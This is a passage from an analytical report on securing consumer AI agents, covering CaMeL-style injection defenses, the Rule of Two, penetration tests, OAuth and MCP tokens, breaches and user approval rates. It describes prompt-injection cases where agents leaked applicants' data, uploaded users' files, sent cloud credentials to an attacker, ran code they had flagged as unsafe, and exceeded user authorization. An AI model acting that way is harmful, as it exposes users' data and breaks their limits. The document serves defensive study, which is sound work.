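*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose Ruth writes, "Send my itinerary to the hotel. The address is in their last email."

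1. A "privileged" model sees Ruth's sentence but none of her mail. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the itinerary.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels the address as coming from an outside email.
4. Before the itinerary goes out, a policy looks at the label. If the address isn't one that Ruth already trusts, the interpreter refuses or asks her.

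A malicious instruction in the hotel's email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. DeepMind's researchers found this weakness in the two-model arrangement, which Willison had proposed in 2023. The labels and the policy are meant to fix it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the separation works when several agents cooperate, using 949 attacks on each model in office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, an extended version that also controls what passes between agents.

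| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the average without CaMeL. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects weakness more than resistance, since it also failed most of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero does not mean it is immune to adaptive attacks. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so these results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

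Every attack that got past the individual agents' CaMeL used the same gap. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details and put a summary of them into its instructions to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as its user's request, including a sentence that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

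CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The success rate fell partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. Wrenfield's assistant would have to know the format of airline notices in advance, but airlines write them in many different ways.

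Labels can also spread until they restrict almost everything, a problem known as label creep. An agent that reads one sensitive document passes the document's label to whatever it produces next, and every agent that receives that output picks up the label too. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the fraction of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, sending all communication through one central agent raised that fraction by about five percentage points compared with an ideal layout.

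Connecting agents directly reduced the spread, and so did keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents. But no layout prevented it, and the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues simulated the agents without a language model, so they measured restrictions rather than failed tasks. They conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels. Wrenfield could do this by treating a booking number from an email as verified when its code finds that the number matches one of Ruth's own bookings.

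Later systems have tried to make CaMeL stricter or easier to verify:

- *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticized the restricted version of Python that CaMeL's programs use, because some features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) replaced the interpreter with one that its designers had formally verified, and found further holes in CaMeL's defenses. They tested it only on banking tasks and had to relax the defenses for some of them.
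- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any tool runs. A rule might be that an agent must confirm an alert before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the model, which tries to repair the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it can also reject safe programs.

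None of this would have helped Meta without the missing comparison, because the attackers were the users and CaMeL treats what the user types as trusted.

### Limits on combining three capabilities

Tracking every value is a lot of work, and it is easier to check which capabilities an agent has at the same time. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a secret and follow a stranger's instruction to send it out. *ASTELD* (2026) calls prompt injection under these conditions an authorization bypass.

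The Rule of Two turns this into a design limit. An agent may do at most two of three things at once: read untrusted input, reach private data, and change things or send data out. Wrenfield's assistant does all three when it reads Ruth's mail, opens her booking and pays a refund. To follow the rule strictly, Wrenfield would have to give up one of them. It could, for example, have ordinary code extract the flight number and date from airline notices, so that the model never reads the messages.

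A team of agents can break the rule even when each agent satisfies it, so checking each one separately isn't enough. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which builds protections for agents on a small operating-system kernel, describes a team in which one agent reads outside email, another reads private records, and both send text to a third that can make payments. Each agent might satisfy the rule, but the team has all three capabilities. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, directly or through other agents, and that agent can change something or send something out. The proposed repair passes on only fixed fields from the email, so that no model reads the sender's own words.

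Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, enforces limits on combinations while the agents work. Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the actions it may take (*A*), the kinds of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, software combines the scopes like this:

*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

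The new agent gets only the permissions that both scopes contain and is subject to every prohibition in either. The software also records what the agents have done in the session, so it can allow an agent to read a confidential document or send an outside email, but refuse the email if the agent has already read the document.

Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. In four sets of tasks, the success rate of data thefts fell from 75–100% to zero. The checks took less than a millisecond, but the agents' task success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

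Blocking outside communication can be harder than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a leak from Claude Cowork, which works on files on a user's computer. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, and one of them had to be Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for that service. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

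Anthropic's fix now rejects any request that doesn't carry the credential issued for that session. The original mistake was like checking that Ruth's refund goes to a real bank without checking whose account it is.

The Rule of Two, which limits an agent to two of three capabilities, also prevents only some failures. Meta's recovery tool took requests from strangers and could send password resets. If it couldn't read private data, it complied with the rule and still gave strangers access to other people's accounts.

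### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

In a penetration test, a company lets security specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products. Outside researchers rarely see the code of such products.

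In one product, an assistant helped programmers fix bugs. When the owner of a repository tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, looked through the code and proposed a repair. Anyone who could write a bug report could hide instructions in it that the assistant would see but a person reading the page wouldn't. The testers could influence the proposed repairs this way.

The testers could also take over the machine the assistant ran on. The assistant's makers allowed only a list of approved commands and banned some risky options. But some approved commands had less familiar features that could start other programs, and the filter missed them. Control of the machine let the testers reach storage with copies of other customers' code.

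The makers had relied on the owner's approval and told the testers that by tagging a report, the owner consented to everything the agent did. But an owner can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. The makers also relied on monitoring built for ordinary software, which raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from inside the company's systems. When an attack failed, the assistant's detailed reply helped the attacker improve the next attempt, so Wrenfield's refund service should return only a refusal to the model and record the reason in its own log.

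The other product let customers build their own agents and give them tools. A model recognized one of the testers' programs as possibly unsafe and ran it anyway. The testers could also start a custom tool from a debugging page without involving a model, so any safety training in the model could not prevent the tool from running. The environment had no limits on outgoing connections, and data from one session remained available in later ones.

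Eykholt and colleagues then examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had gained many defenses, but its main session still ran by default with all the user's permissions. Its lists of permitted actions applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority, so users could easily weaken them by mistake.

These two products show the difference between a filter that looks for dangerous text and a check on what an action will do, though two cases are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. A list of patterns will miss some harmful commands because there are countless ways to write them, whereas a refund call has only a few fields to check. For tools that run arbitrary code, Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating the code as untrusted and running it in a sandbox that allows only approved outgoing connections.

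### Allowed actions that the user did not intend

Ruth has two trips to Lisbon, one in May and one in September. She writes, "Cancel my Lisbon trip", and the model cancels the one in May, but she meant the one in September. She is signed in, both bookings are hers, and cancelling trips is part of the task, so every comparison in the operator's code passes. Muruaga accepts the same limit for his design, which restricts what an agent may do but can't tell whether a permitted action is the right one.

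Mistakes like this can happen without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gave four models 286 tasks, each with a statement of what the user had authorized. Over 6,864 runs, the agents exceeded that authority in 19.2% of the tasks. Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did, and letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably reduce it. Code can stop an agent from exceeding its authority only where somebody has turned the limits into rules, and Ruth's sentence didn't even say which trip she meant.

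An attacker can also get the user to make the request. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the real user, so she would have passed an identity check, and there was no outside document for the model to flag as untrusted. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files Claude could open and the addresses it could contact would have stopped the attack.

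Limits like those don't help Ruth, because her assistant has to be able to cancel trips. Wrenfield can ask her to confirm, or its code can hold the cancellation for an hour before sending it to the airline and show her an undo button. The delay does no harm unless the deadline for free cancellation falls within that hour, which the code can check in the booking record.

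## How an assistant gets and uses access to a person's accounts

Wrenfield can check every refund because it holds the booking records. Ruth's mail is on another company's servers, and the assistant can read it only if the mail provider accepts the request. Companies usually arrange this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one company's software limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. The mail provider issues Wrenfield an access token with a scope, the list of permissions that Ruth agreed to.

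### Linking a mailbox with OAuth

OAuth has several procedures for issuing tokens. SecureAuth, which sells login software, singles out two of them. In the client credentials grant, a program gets a token in its own name and no person takes part. In the authorization code grant, a person logs in and agrees. Ruth's mailbox needs the authorization code grant, which works like this:

1. Before any customer connects a mailbox, Wrenfield registers its app with the mail provider and receives an identifier and a secret. The provider controls this step and can review the app or turn it away.
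2. Ruth taps "Connect my mail". Wrenfield sends her browser to the provider with its identifier and a list of the permissions it wants. Wrenfield controls the list and, under least privilege, should ask only to read mail.
3. The provider has Ruth log in on its own page, so Wrenfield never sees her password, and then shows her which company is asking and for what. Ruth decides whether to agree, but the provider writes the screen and decides whether she can accept one permission and refuse another.
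4. The provider sends her browser back to Wrenfield with a one-time code. Wrenfield's server exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token, which it can use later to get new access tokens. The provider decides how long each token lasts.
5. Wrenfield stores the tokens. It has sole control of this step, and neither Ruth nor the provider can see whether it encrypts them or which employees can read them.
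6. When the model asks to search the mailbox, the harness attaches the access token to the request. Wrenfield controls which requests it makes. The provider checks the token's validity, expiry and scope, and controls which requests it answers.
7. The access token expires, often after about an hour, and Wrenfield uses the refresh token to get another. Ruth doesn't have to be there. The provider can refuse, but otherwise this can go on for months.
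8. Ruth revokes the access, either on the provider's settings page or in Wrenfield's app. Wrenfield and the provider can each end the connection too.

The mail provider can influence six of these eight steps, so CoSAI's omission of a column for the account host is serious.

The one-time code in step 4 passes through Ruth's browser, where malicious software could copy it. OAuth has a defense called PKCE. Wrenfield generates a random string *v* for each request and at first sends only its hash *H(v)*, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse. When Wrenfield exchanges the code, it sends *v*, and the provider checks that *v* produces the same hash. Someone who has copied the code and the hash still can't get a token without *v*.

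The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Definitive Catch-Up Guide to Agentic AI Authentication* explains that the agent's software contacts the linked service, so the model never needs to see a token. If an operator puts the token in the prompt, an attacker could get the model to repeat it.

Revoking access on the provider's settings page is safer than using a "disconnect" button in the operator's app. The button may delete Wrenfield's copy of the token without cancelling the token with the provider, so a copy that someone else had taken would still work. Neither method retrieves mail that the assistant has already copied.

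### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

With plain OAuth, Wrenfield has to write separate code for every mail provider and calendar it supports. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives these connections a common format. The harness contains an MCP client, and each service, or someone else on its behalf, runs an MCP server that offers tools. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents and notes that the protocol follows the draft of OAuth 2.1.

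When an MCP client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the call and returns the address of a document that names the login service it trusts. The client looks up that service, sends the user there to log in and approve access, receives a token, and repeats the call. The client must use PKCE when obtaining the token.

Since June 2025 the MCP specification has also required the client to name the server it wants the token for, and the server to reject tokens meant for any other server. Suppose Ruth connects her mail and a stranger's weather tool, and both use the same login service. Without this rule, the stranger could use the token she gave the weather tool to read her mail.

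Under a related rule, an MCP server that calls another service must get its own token for that service. If a small company runs an MCP server in front of Ruth's mail provider, the server may not forward the token it received from Wrenfield. If it did, the mail provider couldn't tell which company was calling, and the server could become a confused deputy.

MCP makes authorization optional, though, so Wrenfield can't assume that a server checks authorization just because its vendor claims to support MCP. Even when a server requires a token, the token only grants access to the server. Whether the call's recipient or amount is acceptable still depends on the operator's policy check or on the service behind the tool.

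MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, a feature called elicitation. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* points out that an agent could use this to collect a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but Ruth can't be expected to know that.

### Tokens, browser sessions and passwords

Many assistants reach accounts without OAuth. A browser agent clicks through a website in a browser where the person has already logged in. When Ruth logged in, the site gave her browser a session cookie, a value that the browser returns with every request, and the site treats any request with that cookie as hers. Or Ruth can simply type her password into the assistant and let it log in. The account host sees something different in each case:

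| | Scoped token | Browser agent in Ruth's session | Shared password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the host sees | Wrenfield's app, acting for Ruth | Ruth's own browser | A login by Ruth, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine |
| What the host can limit | Permissions, lifetime, number of requests, or the whole app | Only what it would limit for Ruth herself | The same, plus a second factor at login |
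| How Ruth ends it | Revokes the connection | Stops the agent or logs out | Changes her password and ends open sessions |

With a token, the mail provider can block Wrenfield for every customer at once if something goes wrong, and its log separates what Ruth read from what the app read. With the other two methods, the log records all activity as Ruth's. If she later disputes a purchase, the shop has the same evidence whether she or the agent clicked the button. NIST calls this an accountability gap and says that businesses serving consumers may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when users share their credentials.

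The host can still require a fresh login or a second factor before a payment or a change of address. This stops an assistant only if the assistant can't complete the check itself. If the host emails Ruth a six-digit code and her assistant can read her email, the assistant can enter the code.

Some operators make their browser agents recognizable. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, cryptographically signs its web requests so that sites can verify their source. The signature identifies the software but not what Ruth allowed it to do. An operator can also set its own limits, such as a list of permitted sites, but the account host can't see or test them. So browser access leaves the operator responsible for nearly all of the authorization boundary, even though the operator doesn't hold the account's records.

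The problem is worse when an agent is installed on Ruth's laptop under her own user account, because it may be able to access every file and logged-in session she has. NIST recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox for such agents.

People use browser agents and shared passwords partly because many sites offer no scoped token for the task. Contract and law determine whether a site may forbid agents, but withholding tokens doesn't keep them out, and it makes those that come harder to detect. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as still at an early stage.

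### What scopes leave out

Scoped tokens are the best of the three, but they are still too broad. Mail providers typically offer one permission to read mail and another to send it. If Wrenfield gets permission to send so that the assistant can write to Ruth's hotel, the same token also permits sending her itinerary to a stranger or a message to everyone she knows, because the scope doesn't specify the recipient, the contents or the task.

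Permission to read email also gives more access than it seems to. Most websites let people reset a password by email, so software that can read Ruth's whole mailbox can get into many of her other accounts. She agreed to let Wrenfield find airline notices, and the consent screen probably didn't mention that this could expose other accounts, such as her bank account.

According to NIST, dissatisfaction with static, coarse scopes led to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. Instead of asking for "send mail", the app describes the particular action. For Ruth's hotel, the request might contain:

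```
action:      send one message
recipient:   reservations@hotel.example
attachment:  itinerary.pdf
expires:     in 10 minutes
```

The mail provider can enforce all of this. It can't tell whether Ruth has a booking at the hotel, so Wrenfield would still have to check its own records. But the mail provider's check works even when someone has broken into Wrenfield.

The extension only provides the format, so each account host has to decide which details it will accept and write the code to enforce them. The format suits payments well, because a payment has a payee and an amount. Permission to read is harder to define, because a mail server can't check for "emails about my cancelled flight". It could check for "messages from this airline in the last 30 days", which would keep the assistant away from password resets. Narrow permissions also mean more requests for approval, and people who see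 too many stop reading them.

In its reply to NIST's request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, says identity systems don't currently deliver the fine-grained results that people and agents expect. Until hosts offer finer-grained access, Wrenfield can build a small separate service that holds the broad token and offers the assistant a single function, such as "get airline notices". An injected instruction then can't reach the rest of the mailbox. But anyone who steals the token can reach everything it covers, because only Wrenfield's code limits the access.

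### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When the assistant calls Wrenfield's refund service, the service should know that Ruth is the customer and that an agent is acting for her. An OAuth extension called token exchange makes this possible. Software hands in a token it holds and receives a different one for the next service. The new token can name only Ruth, which the standard calls impersonation, or it can name Ruth and the assistant, which it calls delegation:

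```
subject:   Ruth
actor:     Wrenfield assistant
audience:  Wrenfield refund service
scope:     create refund
expires:   10:05
```

This is close to what Lampson and colleagues wanted a guard to receive. The refund service can now let Ruth claim any amount through the website but cap what the assistant can claim for her. NIST likewise wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

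Suppose the assistant passes the hotel part of a trip to a hotel agent run by another company. The hotel agent should get only the permissions it needs. These should be a subset of the assistant's permissions, which should be a subset of those Ruth granted. Muruaga's scopes narrow permissions in the same way inside one system.

One way to enforce narrower permissions at each step is to make every agent get a new token from the issuing service, which grants only narrower ones. Transaction Tokens, a draft standard that NIST mentions, aims to carry the details of the original request along the chain so that permissions shrink as agents pass them on. In ordinary token exchange, a token can list earlier agents in the chain for the record, but the token exchange standard requires services to base their decision only on the user and the current agent.

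Another way needs no contact with the issuer. Google researchers described it in 2014 under the name macaroons. The mail provider creates a token with an identifier *id* and signs it using a secret key *k*:

*s₀ = HMAC(k, id)*

HMAC is a function that anyone with the key can compute and nobody can run backward. To restrict the token, the assistant adds a condition *c₁*, such as "read only messages from the hotel", and computes a new signature with the old one as the key:

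*s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)*

It passes on the token with *c₁* and *s₁* but without *s₀*. The hotel agent can add further conditions in the same way. It can't remove *c₁*, because that requires *s₀*, which it can't compute from *s₁*. The mail provider knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check every condition. This only works if the provider supports such tokens.

Both methods limit what the hotel agent can do with Ruth's accounts, but neither stops the assistant from copying large parts of her mailbox into the message it sends to that agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

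### Revoking access during a long task

On Friday Ruth asks the assistant to rearrange a two-week trip, but on Saturday she changes her mind and disconnects her mailbox. The mail provider cancels the refresh token immediately, but the current access token may keep working because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. If access tokens last for a time *L*, the assistant can keep using the mailbox for up to *L* after she disconnects it, and for *L*/2 on average if she disconnects it at a random moment.

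Delegation can extend this if each agent can exchange its token for one with a full new lifetime and nobody checks whether Ruth's original permission still stands. An agent can make the exchange just before its own token expires, so a chain of *n* tokens can last almost *n* × *L*. With one-hour tokens and three agents, the last agent could still be working nearly three hours after Ruth withdrew her permission.

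The simplest fix is to let no token expire later than the token it came from, which brings the limit back to *L*. Another is to check with the issuer every time a token is used, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds a request to each call, and no call works while the issuer is down. Wrenfield could reasonably limit these checks to actions it can't undo, such as cancelling a non-refundable room. Booth and colleagues list as open questions how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether permissions can change when an agent gains new tools partway through a task.

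Cutting off access can also leave a job half done. If the assistant has cancelled Ruth's old hotel and not yet booked the new one, revoking its access leaves her without a room. She needs a stop button that finishes or reverses the current step and then tells her what has changed. Only Wrenfield can build this, since the mail provider and the hotel don't know the task. But if a thief has the token, the provider should cut it off at once and deal with unfinished bookings later.

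### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

An operator that connects many customers' accounts holds a large store of access tokens, and a thief who steals them can get into those accounts without tricking a model.

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owns Drift, a product that puts a chat agent on a company's website. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Between August 8 and August 18, 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of their Salesforce accounts. After an investigation by Mandiant, Salesloft said that the attackers had been inside its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June, and had then got into Drift's AWS environment and taken the tokens there. Google said that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google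 Workspace accounts.

Salesloft held the tokens, and their scope covered far more than a website chat needs at any one moment. Cloudflare, an affected customer, reported that the attackers had copied the text of its support cases, and it found 104 of its own access tokens in that text. Customers had pasted secrets into support requests, so one stolen credential exposed others.

Nothing tied the tokens to Salesloft's own machines. They were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key, as Silverlock's design does. The app signs each request with the key, and the account host rejects any request without the right signature. The attackers were already inside the environment where Drift kept its credentials, so DPoP would have helped only if the key had been stored where they couldn't copy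 it, such as in a hardware module.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Every connection carried Drift's identity, so they could cancel them all at once, which they couldn't have done if customers had shared their passwords instead. But that identity had also made the attackers' requests look like Drift's for ten days. Salesforce, unlike any single customer, was in a position to notice that a chat product had started exporting whole tables of records for many customers.

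### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites for software developers, disclosed a break-in on April 19, 2026. It traced the attack to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had connected to their work Google Workspace account. Attackers who had broken into Context.ai used that connection to take over the account and reach some of Vercel's internal systems. There they could read customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys, unless the customer had marked them as sensitive.

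Context.ai held the token. It said the employee had signed up for its consumer office product with a work address and granted all the access the product asked for, and that Vercel's Google Workspace settings had apparently allowed this. Context.ai had an obvious interest in saying so because it had lost the token, but its point about the settings is fair. Google lets a company's administrators decide which outside apps employees may connect, and a rule requiring approval for broad permissions would have stopped this connection or at least made somebody look at it.

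Vercel's customers were in the worst position because they had no dealings with Context.ai, and most had probably never heard of it. A person who connects a personal mailbox to an outside app is in much the same position as Vercel's employee, except that no administrator could have blocked the connection. If the account host doesn't review the app when it registers, nobody does so for the consumer.

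In both thefts, most of the duty fell on the company that stored the tokens. Wrenfield could reduce the damage from a similar break-in by asking for read access only, deleting tokens for customers who haven't used the feature in months, and storing the rest where the assistant's servers can use but not export them.

### Answers in a shared channel

A token limits what an agent may read, but not who reads the agent's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation's white paper. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, and a junior analyst in the channel asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent uses the officer's permissions to open the budget files and posts an answer that includes the chief executive's salary. Every access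 was allowed, but everyone in the channel can now see the salary.

Kolhe's remedy is to work out who will see the answer before fetching anything. If the channel has *n* members and *Dᵢ* is the set of documents that member *i* may read, the agent may use only

*D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ*

the documents that all of them may read. The agent gets a token for that set, so it never retrieves the salary file, and no filter has to catch the figure afterward. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells this kind of access control.

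The rule works for a small, stable group, but in a channel of 200 people that includes one outside contractor, the agent could use almost nothing. Someone who joins next week can usually scroll back and read this week's answers, so the rule would also have to account for people who aren't members yet. A simpler rule for many cases is to use the permissions of whoever asked the question and send the answer only to that person.

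A strict rule that lets an assistant use only data everyone in a chat has permission to read would be too restrictive for friends planning a trip. Suppose Ruth adds Wrenfield's assistant to a group chat and somebody asks when her flight lands. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't use her email to answer because nobody else in the group has permission to read it, even though Ruth would happily share the arrival time. The assistant could instead show Ruth the answer privately and let her decide whether to post it.

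Kolhe also lists four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, including EchoLeak, as examples of the same failure, but the comparison is loose. In Salesforce's Agentforce, a stranger could plant instructions in a web form and have the agent send customer data to an address on the approved list. The address's domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. No channel was involved, so this flaw calls for a check on the destination. In ServiceNow's assistant, an attacker who knew a person's email address could link to that person's account, because the product accepted the address together with a secret built into its code. Computing permissions for the audience would not have helped, since the system treated the attacker as the victim. This case is closer to the Instagram takeovers.

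No single company has all the information for the audience check. The file service records who may open each document, the chat service records who is in the channel, and the operator has to check with both before the agent answers. Booth and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent combines several harmless documents into an answer more sensitive than any of them, and ask how anyone would decide who may see that answer.

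### NIST's guidance and its intended readers

NIST has published most of its work on agents' identities in 2026, nearly all of it for organizations. In a February concept paper, open for comment until April 2, Booth and colleagues propose a demonstration project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents inside a company. The three possible uses are helping employees with everyday work, analyzing security data, and developing software. They postpone work on external agents from untrusted sources and say that future rounds could cover public-facing agents or those that individuals use. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

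The project sensibly starts with companies, where an employer can see both the agent and the systems it uses, but this is the easier half of the problem. Wrenfield could use the results for its own refund service. They wouldn't help a mail provider decide how to treat Wrenfield's assistant, or a shop decide how to treat a browser agent it has never dealt with.

The August post, written for businesses already deploying agents, argues that they are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing credentials, using tokens that never seem to expire, and granting broad access, although standards for short-lived, narrow tokens exist. That is true of systems a company runs itself, but when Wrenfield connects to someone else's service, it can use only the kinds of token that the account host offers. NIST concedes that consumer products are the greater challenge, since a business has little or no control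 over the agent's identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with principles for designers of the systems that issue and manage agents' identities.

The guidance on tokens applies more directly to the account host. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from December 2025, addressed government agencies and cloud service providers. NIST (2026) published the final version on September 15. The consultancy KPMG advised organizations not to wait for the final version before reviewing how they validate tokens, tightening the rules on which service each token is for, and clarifying with their cloud providers who is responsible for what. The guidance is voluntary, and KPMG expected further guidance specific to AI agents.

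The token guidance covers a large mail provider that is also a cloud provider. The concept paper covers a travel company with an assistant, at least for its internal systems. None of these documents is written for Ruth, and NIST has so far put off addressing the connection between her mailbox and Wrenfield's assistant, where the token passes from one company to the other.

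## What can be left to the consumer

Ruth used her phone to connect her mailbox to Wrenfield's assistant in about a minute, and she had no security team or administrator to check the permissions first. Cloud providers leave managing access settings to the customer, but they assume the customer is an organization. How much of that work a private person can do depends on what she knows, what she can see, what terms she can get and which settings she can change.

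### A private user and a business customer

| | Business customer of a cloud service | Private user of an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Can hire people who understand permissions and test them | Knows what she wants done, but often not what a permission allows |
| Visibility | Has logs, audit reports and test accounts | Sees the chat, the consent screen and whatever history the app shows |
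| Bargaining power | Can negotiate terms if it is large enough | Accepts the standard terms or goes without |
| Configuration | Sets rules for all its staff and can lock them | Has the settings that the operator chose to offer |

Suppliers treat business customers and consumers differently, even though some businesses are hardly better equipped than Ruth to manage security. A two-person travel agency has no security staff, and Capital One misconfigured its firewall despite having a large security team.

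In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each action, the default in Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the mode stayed optional on the Enterprise plan at first to give administrators time to review it. Administrators can also lock the setting for all their staff. Individual subscribers got a week's warning and a notice inside the product, and Anthropic did not change any default they had pinned. They can also switch the mode off, but they have no administrator to assess whether they should.

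Even specialists have poor visibility into AI agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents but couldn't see how any of them stored its users' rules, because the code was closed. In *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

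### What Ruth can and can't do

Ruth can choose which accounts to link, and she is best placed to decide whether the convenience is worth it. She is also the only person who knows which Lisbon trip she meant to cancel. She can turn on two-factor authentication, which protected Instagram users from the takeovers of 2026, and she can revoke access and report anything that looks wrong.

Even the duties left to the consumer depend partly on the operator. Vogel recounts TechCrunch's reporting on Instinct, a personal assistant app. One tester received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected the account, and another couldn't get his data deleted. The first tester had done everything a user can do, and only the app's message showed her that disconnecting hadn't fully worked.

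People may also link too many accounts to an agent. Participants in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage people's privacy across their accounts, tended to trust the agents too far and hand over too much. The features they liked best, such as saving effort and covering every account, make it harder to notice an agent's mistakes.

Other duties can't be left to the consumer. To judge hidden instructions, she would have to read every message before the assistant did and predict how the model would respond. She also can't check how Wrenfield stores her tokens, or whether the code will carry out the refund that the app shows her for approval.

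### How often people approve

Operators often leave some of these judgments to the user through approval prompts, which ask her to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers and should understand a technical prompt better than Ruth does.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, analyzed millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

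People probably shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. Manual approval was the default, though, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* acknowledges that part of the shift may simply be users adjusting the product to their taste. Either way, users can only interrupt an agent if they are watching it, and people want assistants partly so that they don't have to watch.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate would be correct if at least 97% of the requests were safe, so Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared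 after 50 or more prompts.

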